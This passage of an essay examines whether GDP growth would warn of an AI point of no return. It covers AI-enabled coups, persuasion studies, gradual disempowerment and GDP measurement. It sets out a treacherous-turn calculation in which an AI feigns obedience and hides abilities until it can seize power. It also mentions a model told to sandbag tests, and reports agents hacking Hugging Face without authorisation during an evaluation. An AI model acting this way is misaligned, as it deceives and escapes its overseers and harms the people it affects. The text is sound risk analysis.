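If an AI only had to neutralise the few people trying to restrain it, it could do so in weeks, and an official decision that a safety scheme is good enough would not immediately change GDP growth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* adds that AI systems with conflicting aims would still share an interest in weakening the people who want to restrain them all. Even if no AI had aims of its own, the leaders of a company or government project could dismiss the risk and use their AI to win the argument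 against those people.

Seizing power without a large share of the economy looks harder than it did in 2020, when Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group. By late 2026 the people publicly worried about runaway AI progress included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so an AI would now have to win over or outmanoeuvre some of the people who build it.

### Coups by the people who control AI

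Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. It describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or go on strike. If AI did their jobs and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. According to Forethought, many researchers and industry leaders thought in 2025 that such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

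The first two columns of the table follow Forethought's account, and the third is a rough judgement of how much the build-up to each kind of coup would raise output.

| Way of seizing power | What has to exist first | Likely effect on output beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to military AI that obeys one leader | Autonomous weapons and robots in much of the armed forces | Moderate, through military spending |
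| Using hidden loyalties in military AI | The same forces, and secret influence over how a developer trains its AI | Moderate |
| Hacking military AI | The same forces, and a large lead in hacking | Moderate |
| Secretly building a private force | Automated weapons research and manufacturing | Possibly very large |
| Using AI advice to stage an ordinary coup or remove checks on a leader | Exclusive access to a much better adviser | Little or none |

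Plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a country that spends 3% of GDP on its military doubled that within a year and spent no less on anything else, its growth would rise from 3% to about 6%, which is noticeable but well short of 9%. Even if the country made up a quarter of the world economy, world growth would rise by less than one percentage point.

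Ordinary coups need less preparation, and more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. An elected leader with an exceptional AI strategist might not need soldiers. He could win elections by large margins, find legal loopholes and weaken courts and legislatures one at a time. That could take years, while a military coup might take days once the plotters had the right systems in place.

Outsiders might not know how far the preparations had gone. When Forethought published its analysis, AI companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. An executive could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that inspectors would underestimate it.

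Forethought argues that a coup in one country could lead to a takeover of the world if that country were far ahead in AI. The plotters might not keep power, because an AI that only appeared to serve them could take over once they had removed everyone else's means of resisting.

### Damage to judgement and catastrophes caused by one actor

AI could also cause a point of no return without anyone seizing power, for instance if AI persuasion ruined public debate about AI risk. Persuasive systems would have to be cheap and widely used for this to happen, but they wouldn't have to make anyone more productive. A persuasion campaign would add only its own cost to GDP, even if it changed a million votes.

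This route would probably take years, however, because people would have to lose trust in many institutions, and some would notice and push back. Growth could well accelerate in the meantime. The route overlaps with the slow loss of human influence, and it is weaker support than a quick coup for the claim that a point of no return would come before growth accelerates.

One actor could cause a catastrophe much faster than world growth could accelerate. A sufficiently destructive act might need only one group that is able and willing to carry it out, while raising world growth takes the cooperation of millions of firms and customers. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth. An AI might deliberately cause a catastrophe if it expected people to replace it with systems that had opposing aims, or if it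 could survive and rebuild. It might also threaten one as blackmail.

Output would fall in such a catastrophe, so growth figures could give no warning. But if Kokotajlo's count is right, dozens of actors have had the means and none has used them, so capability isn't enough. AI would increase the danger mainly by giving the means to people more willing to use them, or by being more willing to use them itself.

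### The incentive to wait

An AI that expects people to stop it has a reason to behave well until it can win. Let p₁ be its chance of success if it acts now and p₂ its chance if it acts later. Let s be the chance that, by then, it is still running with the same aims and nobody has found it out. If it doesn't mind the delay, waiting is better when

s × p₂ > p₁.

Suppose an AI would have a 5% chance of seizing power if it tried today, a 60% chance if it tried next year, and a 50% chance of lasting until then. Waiting gives it a 30% chance, six times as high. In the meantime, it would have good reason to look obedient and hide any ability that might alarm its developers.

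If the developer is almost certain to replace the AI within the year, so that s is only 5%, waiting gives the AI a 3% chance of success, and it does better by acting at once. It would probably fail, and people would get a warning. Replacing models often could therefore lead AIs with dangerous aims to reveal them. Frequent replacement wouldn't have this effect if the AI expects its successor to share its aims, as in AI 2027, where one system designs the next to serve it.

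The Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor in 1532 by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. Kokotajlo treats this as a precedent for what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong.

If an AI may be waiting for a better chance, the absence of failed takeovers is weak evidence of safety. But waiting also gives the economy more time to accelerate. People will only keep an AI running if it is useful to them, and if they use it widely, it raises output while it waits. In the earlier example with invented dates, takeover came in year 2.5 and growth accelerated in year 4, so if the AI had waited two more years, growth would have accelerated first. A patient AI could take over before growth accelerates mainly when its developer keeps it for internal use or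 when the economy is slow to adopt it.

### Factories, rivals and revenue

An AI in a data centre depends on people and factories for electricity, spare parts and new chips. If it turned those people against it, it would eventually stop running unless robots could replace them. Enough robots to run a modern supply chain could also raise output enormously, so growth would have to come first.

This is a good argument against an AI doing without people from the start, but a weaker one against an AI that rules through them. Power stations usually keep running after a coup, because their staff still need their wages. An AI that controlled a government could leave the existing economy in place and build robots later. Until it had built them, it would be vulnerable, because the people it depended on might discover what had happened and refuse to cooperate.

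Another objection, which Kokotajlo attributes to Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, is that one entity would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. China, for instance, is far more capable than any one person, yet it can't conquer the world. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by brute force, and growth would very likely have accelerated by then. But that share is only an upper limit on what a takeover requires. The case for an early takeover depends on the true requirement being hundreds or thousands of times lower, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

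Rivals and defenders would have AI too. The skills needed to find a weakness in a computer system can also help its owner repair it, and an opposition party could hire an AI strategist as good as the president's. Forethought accepts that if everyone had these capabilities, they could keep one another in check. Its argument therefore depends on a few people having far better AI than anyone else. It expects this because training costs are rising, governments may merge AI projects for security reasons, and companies use their models internally for months before releasing them.

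A lead of a few months matters more when research is faster. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Defenders therefore have the best chance if progress stays gradual or access to AI stays wide.

Earning money or building factories would be hard to hide. Forethought acknowledges that building up a military force is slow and visible today. In its example of a private build-up, a company first raises trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and then fills factories with robots. If that added $3 trillion to American output in a year, it would raise growth in the economy of about $30 trillion by 10 percentage points. World growth would rise by only three points, so a national figure would give a much clearer warning. Growth statistics would be quite useful for detecting this kind of takeover,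 but nearly useless if a leader took control of money, weapons and factories that already existed.

### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo cites the expansion of the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. In his view, the point of no return had passed for everyone else. In the year 1000 it was unclear whose culture, if any, would come to dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear. Yet on his graph, world output in 1700 still seems to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth became much faster around 1850.

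A commenter on the essay replied that growth was already rising by 1700. He used population figures, which are a reasonable guide because income per person changed slowly at the time. The last column of the table shows average growth in world output, calculated from the estimates Kokotajlo posted in reply.

| Period | British population, growth per year | Spanish population, growth per year | World population, growth per year | World output, growth per year |
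|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1000 BC to 1000 AD | – | – | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% | – |

These rates were high for the time, though they look tiny today. The commenter pointed out that if the world had grown by 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have grown about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

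Kokotajlo replied that growth had sometimes been just as fast in individual centuries before 1500. Until about 1700, an observer could have attributed the rise to chance or to recovery from disasters, and by then it was too late for the conquered peoples. But he agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, and conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought that a point of no return can come at a very different time from faster growth.

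His concession was right. World output grew about 2.6 times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries. The same proportional increase today would take growth from 3% to almost 8%, close to Kokotajlo's threshold of 9%. So Europe's rise to dominance and the first acceleration happened over roughly the same two centuries. The early conquests are a better precedent, since Portugal held key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 and the Aztec capital fell in 1521, when most of that acceleration was still to come. They also show that people can lose their independence before growth has changed enough for anyone to be sure of it.

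The comparison has other limits. The European empires were whole societies with farms, shipyards and taxpayers, while an AI might begin with a few data centres. Colonial trade may have caused some of the growth, so the conquests and the growth may not have been independent. Kokotajlo himself called the analogy far from perfect, and could not settle on a historical counterpart to an AI that turns against its makers. The pace would also differ. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. On that scale, the two centuries from 1500 to 1700 would take two to 20 years.

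### Cortés in Mexico

The conquest of Mexico is a better guide to how quickly a small force can take over a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to AI Impacts. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán.

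Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. When the people of the capital rose against him, he fought his way out with heavy losses and gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and subjugated their allies too.

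Cortés's campaign took about two years and needed no prior rise in output in Spain or Mexico. He got nearly all his soldiers by exploiting existing divisions. An AI could try to exploit rivalries between parties, companies or countries in the same way.

How relevant this is to AI depends on why Cortés won. Kokotajlo thinks that the Spaniards' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, and that the rest of their advantage came from experience, strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. But a military historian quoted by one reader put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. On this view, horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations would each probably have been decisive. If the historian is right, Cortés's small force had an enormous advantage, and an AI might need one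 too.

Matthew Barnett objected that smallpox was the main cause of the Spanish conquest. It killed a large part of the population, and he argued that such losses also destroy a society's ability to organise. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had already captured the emperor and found important allies before the epidemic reached the Aztecs. He added that even after losing 90% of their strength, the Aztecs would have been far stronger than the Spaniards on paper. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books.

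His best evidence against the disease explanation is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized the Indian Ocean ports. Afonso usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, some of his enemies had more cannon, and plague played no part in his success. But he conquered ports rather than empires, and his ships were much better than any others in the region. None of these men conquered anything like the whole world. Taking one region by surprise is much easier than defeating several nuclear powers that can watch what happens to the first victim and prepare.

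### Hacking and unauthorised action in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, and released GPT-6 Astra two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026).

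This supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument. AI reached an expert level in hacking, a skill that matters for several kinds of takeover, while most executives still reported no effect on their firms' productivity. But controlling a country takes more than breaking into computer systems. The attacker also has to keep control while the owners disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police. Hacking could give an attacker an army only if a country had already handed much of its fighting to autonomous machines. Defenders can use the same skill, and OpenAI planned to give them wider access to it than the public would get.

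AI agents also took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. During a cyber evaluation that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and held back one large training run until 28 August.

The incident shows that agents can harm a real company without a malicious user, but not that they were trying to gain lasting power or could have kept it. They acted openly enough for people to discover them, which a patient system would avoid.

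OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards. Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, which is the most natural reading. But an AI that recognised the test and expected people to stop it would also not have tried, so the result doesn't rule out that Astra is waiting for a chance to succeed.

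### Persuasion in 2026

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

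The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and were paid for their preparation time, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
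| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information, not through any mysterious power over people.

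False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were made up. This is worrying for public debate, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that accurate AI could leave people better informed than existing political campaigns do.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they told a survey, though giving up 21 pence is a much smaller sacrifice than an officer would make by risking prison to join a coup.

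Most of the effect also faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. These were single conversations between strangers, with nobody arguing the other side. A minister's colleagues, rivals and press office would have time to counter the effect of one conversation. An AI adviser that talked to the same minister every day would be more dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

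## Gradual loss of human influence

A minister can lose influence to an AI adviser. If its advice is usually right, he may stop questioning it, and after some years he may no longer know enough to question it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people everywhere could lose their influence in roughly this way, even if no AI system deceived anyone or sought power.

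### Why institutions serve people

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours sets out the reasoning in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions depend on human labour and thinking. AI could end that dependence. In a conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and his co-authors argue that only the need for human participation has kept institutions serving people.

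Workers influence the economy because they can quit and because they spend their wages on what they want firms to make. If AI does their jobs more cheaply, they lose both kinds of influence.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Educated, free citizens made economies more productive and armies stronger. If machines did the producing and the fighting, citizens could only campaign for a larger share of the proceeds. Duvenaud imagines 30–40% of people having nothing else to do, and a government restricting protest because it couldn't survive that much of it. Governments now have to let people move about freely so that they can get to work, but they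 would no longer have that reason for restraint.

Ideas that made people unproductive or got them killed have tended to die out with the groups that held them. Such ideas could spread more easily in a society that no longer relied on human work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, including arguments for giving AI more power.

If people lost influence in one area, they would be more likely to lose it in the others. A company with few employees has less reason to support labour laws, a government that depends on the company's taxes has a reason to side with it, and AI-made media could persuade voters that weaker labour laws are sensible.

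### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano described a similar decline, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error makes AI very good at reaching measurable goals, such as raising profit or lowering reported crime, but much less good at achieving what people actually care about. A police force could lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. Shareholders could try to use their profits to change the world while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded. People would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

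He also described a scenario called "going out with a bang", in which training might produce some AI systems that seek influence and make themselves useful while people could still stop them. Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they all failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which people couldn't get rid of the systems that remained.

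Christiano described what would happen if nobody manages to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Both accounts involve widespread use of AI, so growth would probably accelerate before people lost their influence.

### How much growth displacement would cause

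*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect this order. Once human thinking no longer limits production, growth will probably accelerate until computers and robots become the scarce input. That is also when workers would lose most of their bargaining power.

A simple identity shows how large the acceleration might be. Total pay equals labour's share of output multiplied by output. If labour's share falls from s₀ to s₁ while total real pay changes by a factor P, output must change by a factor of

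G = P × s₀ / s₁.

Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. The table gives the average annual growth that this implies.

| Total real pay by the end | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 28% | 13% | 6.4% |
| Stays the same | 20% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Halves | 12% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

Rapid displacement would therefore push growth past 9% unless pay collapsed, and people would notice a collapse in their pay even without GDP statistics. Slow displacement is harder to detect, because labour could lose most of its share of income over 40 years without average growth ever reaching Kokotajlo's threshold. However, labour's share is only a rough measure of influence, since pensioners have plenty of influence without earning wages.

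### One sequence for each order

In a scenario where growth comes first, AI becomes cheaper than people for most office work in year 0. By year 5, firms have replaced a third of their office staff and the economy is growing at 9% a year. By year 10, robots do much of the manual work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous income. In year 15, ten years after growth accelerated, voters elect a party that promises to put people back in charge. The party fails because nobody can run public services without AI and any country that gave up AI would fall behind its rivals.

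On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a similar account of why people couldn't turn back. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. That many workers would be more than ten for every person alive, so output would almost certainly have surged by then.

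GDP growth could stay near its usual rate if people first lost influence in a few decisive institutions. Suppose several governments use AI for intelligence analysis, military planning, budgets and drafting laws, while cost and regulation keep it out of most workplaces. These departments employ 1% of the workforce. If AI takes over all their work within five years and the staff find equally productive jobs elsewhere, this adds about 1% to output in total, or 0.2% a year, and growth stays close to 3%. Ministers still sign every decision, but by year 5 the experienced officials have left, nobody understands the software that carries out the rules, and each government fears that switching it off would expose the country to its rivals.

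Kulveit's main mechanism gives this second sequence little support. People still do nearly all the work and pay nearly all the taxes, so the government needs them, and a general strike would hurt. The government could also retrain officials, though that might take years. One participant in a 2025 discussion of the paper argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. The loss of influence would more easily become permanent if an AI with its own aims, or a small group, exploited the government's dependence on AI, but that would be a takeover.

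Gradual disempowerment is therefore better evidence that GDP growth would accelerate before a decisive AI transformation than after it. The main exceptions are cases where AI displaces people very slowly, or where a few institutions come to depend on AI in ways people can't undo.

### Dating a gradual point of no return

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from dependence or temporary delegation. Under its definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Observers could measure how much influence people have at a given time, but whether people could regain lost influence depends on what would happen if they tried.

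Suppose that removing AI from government and business would reduce output by 2% this year, and that this loss grows by two percentage points every year. The point of no return would come after four years if the public would accept a loss of at most 10%, and after 14 years if it would accept 30%. Nobody knows in advance how large a loss the public would accept, and a frightening accident could suddenly raise that limit. Christiano raised this difficulty with Kokotajlo.

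Gradual loss of human influence may also have no clear date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. How much influence people have now is also uncertain. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how well institutions serve people today. A forecaster who overrates those institutions will misjudge how much influence people have already lost.

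The British monarchy shows that a loss of power can be hard to date even in hindsight. Kulveit points out that customs officers once collected money the king could spend, whereas today's officials collect it in his name and he has almost no say over it. A critic replied that the process was hardly subtle, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. But later monarchs gave up much of their remaining power peacefully. One could defend 1649, 1688 or a much later date as the point of no return, although execution and revolution gave kings far clearer warnings than a rising growth rate would give humans.

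### Why rising GDP could reassure people

Even if growth accelerates first, people may not treat it as a warning. Duvenaud expects the early years to look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services, perhaps followed by a long comfortable period. In his account, serious economic pressure begins only when people have to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land or energy. People might lose their political influence before then.

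People's incomes could rise greatly in the meantime. If the world economy became 100 times as large and people received only 5% of its output, they would have five times as much as the whole world produces today. A politician who wanted to slow AI down would be asking voters to give up some of that increase. Christiano adds that appearing prosperous is one of the measurable goals AI would be pursuing.

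*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an extreme case, a "Hollow Economy", in which firms find it profitable to deploy AI agents faster than people can check their work. The agents satisfy what their owners measure but not what their owners intended, so recorded activity grows explosively while people's real control shrinks.

Oil states give some idea of how citizens can be prosperous but have little political influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI to one funded by oil, since neither needs its citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about those two countries, but the correction makes them a better example, because their citizens are fairly prosperous and still have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before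 it found oil and remains one, which supports the paper's advice to pass protective laws before the government stops needing its citizens.

### Ownership, votes and aligned AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson criticised Kulveit's argument. He reasoned that if AI systems don't earn wages, their owners receive all the income they produce. If they do, competition between copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. People without wages could live off investments that AI managed for them. Davidson accepted that this could leave most people with little power, but not that everyone would lose power.

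Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but people who live entirely on investments may starve if they lose them. According to Duvenaud, the English aristocracy mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, even though they had owned the land and had the political connections beforehand. But he admitted that he had no conclusive argument against people keeping a small share forever. That share might be enough to live on very well, but it wouldn't guarantee them any say in how society is run.

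Davidson also asked how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, could lose power if their AI was truthful and served them. The AI would warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit answered that an institution's AI may serve the institution rather than the person at its head, who could end up like a constitutional monarch. Another author thought that rivalry could still push leaders to hand over control, much as the AI race already pushes companies to take risks they would rather avoid. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His objection is convincing for the few people at the top, but much less so for everyone else. They could vote for candidates who promise human control, but Duvenaud expects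 that the sacrifice would be too great for any government to keep that promise.

AI could also represent ordinary people, for instance by explaining how a proposed law would affect them and bargaining on their behalf. But this would help only if people listened to the AI, and leaders already ignore good human advisers. Davidson himself sketched a future in which people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells them unwelcome truths.

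### Time to correct course

Davidson's remaining objection was that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, with help from millions of AI researchers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related argument that accounts such as Kulveit's include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the resistance that would slow it down. Societies have repeatedly fought over new technologies, and he expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

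Resistance could make GDP more or less useful as a warning. Protests and strikes might alert people years before growth reached 9%. They might also keep AI out of ordinary workplaces while governments kept using it for defence and policing, which would produce something like the second sequence. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. Resistance could also fail because governments suppressed mass protest, as Duvenaud fears. It is most likely to succeed while employers still need workers, which in most versions means before growth has accelerated very far.

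Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when AI alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. If key institutions depended on AI for a few years, that takeover could become easier while the rest of the economy was still growing at its usual rate.

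## Transformation that real GDP does not record

The arguments so far assume that if AI transformed the economy, real GDP would eventually grow much faster. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that machines could do all the work and make everyone far better off while real GDP growth stayed near its usual rate, or even fell. Official statistics also miss some of the income that AI already generates, for a more mundane reason.

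### Weighting growth by spending

Nobody can add loaves of bread to haircuts, so statisticians average their growth rates instead. Each good's weight is its current share of spending:

g = Σ σ_i g_i.

Here g_i is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, and σ_i is the share of total spending spent on it. If people spend 20% of their money on a good, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real output. Statisticians update these shares as spending changes.

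When a good makes up a small share of GDP, its output has to grow very fast to raise GDP growth much. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026. If this investment doubled in real terms within a year, it would add only about 1.4 percentage points to GDP growth, and less after subtracting imports.

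AI production grows much faster when it is measured by what the equipment can do. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, the economists Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, with better algorithms as the largest cause. But Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) gives their figure for spending on AI computing as only about $250 billion a year, or 0.8% of a $30 trillion economy. Growth of 2,000% makes output 21 times as large, and an index that keeps updating its weights would multiply the 0.8% by ln 21, or about 3. Even if statisticians accepted the whole adjustment and counted all this AI as a final product, it would add roughly 2.5 percentage points a year to American growth, which is a big change but not enough to raise growth from 3% to 9%.

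### Food and string quartets

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that at first produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as it becomes plentiful they spend more of their money on music. Real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

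Now suppose AI speeds up food production tenfold, so that output grows by 50% a year, while the number of concerts still grows by 1%. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Share of spending on food | GDP growth if food output grows 5% a year | GDP growth if food output grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 3% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 4% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% |

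Once food takes up only 4% of spending, the whole economy grows at 3% even though food output rises by half every year.

The concerts act like a weak link, but Trammell's argument could hold even if robots played the music, as long as they improved more slowly at making new goods than at making old ones. He argues that they might, because researchers have to divide their efforts among more products and because producers learn by doing, which takes longer while a product is new and they make little of it.

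Better statistics wouldn't solve this problem. Statisticians could in principle correct for GDP's omission of home cooking and free software, and for gains that the productivity J-curve can hide for a while. But Trammell argues that real GDP reliably tracks prosperity only if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same fraction of their money on each good, however rich they are. In reality, tastes differ and spending shares change with income, so real GDP depends on the order of events. If the quartets disappeared after a century, the economy would have as much food as if nobody had invented them, but its real GDP would be lower.

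Fixing the weights at old prices would be worse. In a comment on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Jess Riedel points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make nearly 10²¹ a year. At 1949 prices, a year's output of transistors would be worth about ten billion times current world GDP.

### Growth under full automation

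The 2025 post also gives an example in which people make a single good, with output growing by 2% a year, until AI takes over all production and makes a new good possible. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for both goods for 14 years. Extra units of the old good become less valuable as people get more of it, but extra units of the new good keep their value, so people put all the additional capacity into the new good. They end up with 66 times as much of the new good as the old one.

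From then on, productivity doubles every year for the old good and stops improving for the new one. The old good stays at 1/67 of spending, because its relative price halves each time its quantity doubles. Real GDP therefore grows by about 1.5% a year (100%/67), slower than before automation.

However, GDP grows by 30% a year during the 14 years in between, so anyone waiting for an acceleration would have seen one. GDP growth also tends to accelerate whenever AI makes existing goods abundant, because people still spend most of their money on those goods at first. Suppose food makes up half of spending when its growth jumps to 50% a year, and each doubling of food relative to concerts halves relative spending on it. GDP growth then starts at about 25%, and takes four years to fall below 9% and eight to fall to 3%. Growth would stay below 9% from the beginning only if food already made up less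 than about 16% of spending.

Trammell's 2026 essay includes a model without this temporary surge. Every good eventually becomes free, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* effectively have, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Real GDP grows at a constant 400% per period. A period can be any length, and if it lasts a century, growth is 4% a year.

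Growth is constant in this model because goods become free on a fixed timetable. If AI compressed a century of that timetable into a decade, growth would rise from 4% to 40% a year. Trammell considers a similar argument powerful, in which robots working at 100 times human speed could produce a thousand years of inventions in ten. But he adds that adding robots may not be able to speed up some research, and that AI could change which goods people invent as well as how quickly.

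### How likely new goods are to keep growth low

Some historical evidence suggests that new goods matter a great deal. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer Americans' welfare from interest rates and from how much money people want in return for risking their lives. They find a five- to sevenfold rise since 1940, versus roughly twofold if they assume that people gain less and less from additional consumption. New and better goods could explain the difference. But the estimates are very sensitive to the interest rate, and one version implausibly has welfare falling by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024.

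Riedel objected that the slowdown in Trammell's 2025 example came from Trammell's assumptions about people's tastes and had little to do with automation. If both goods had existed from the start, growth would still have fallen once people had enough of the old one. Riedel argued that automation usually means making existing things more efficiently, and could think of only one product, a contrived one, that people couldn't make without full automation. Past productivity gains should therefore be a reasonable guide to the gains from AI. Riedel also expected rapid growth as long as some people had unlimited ambitions, such as exploring another galaxy.

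Trammell replied that the technology that automated production would also make the new goods possible, so their arrival wouldn't be a coincidence. After a couple of decades of 30% growth, the economy would be hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows what people that rich would want. But he said he was arguing only that the effect was possible, and that he would be surprised if it outweighed the boost from automation by itself.

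His 2026 essay puts numbers on this. If AI automates everything, his central guess is that growth will peak at one to ten million times today's rate. He gets there by imagining robots that copy themselves as fast as an octopus, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Even with full automation, though, he gives a 25% chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold growth below that level. His overall chance of a peak no higher than ten times today's rate is therefore

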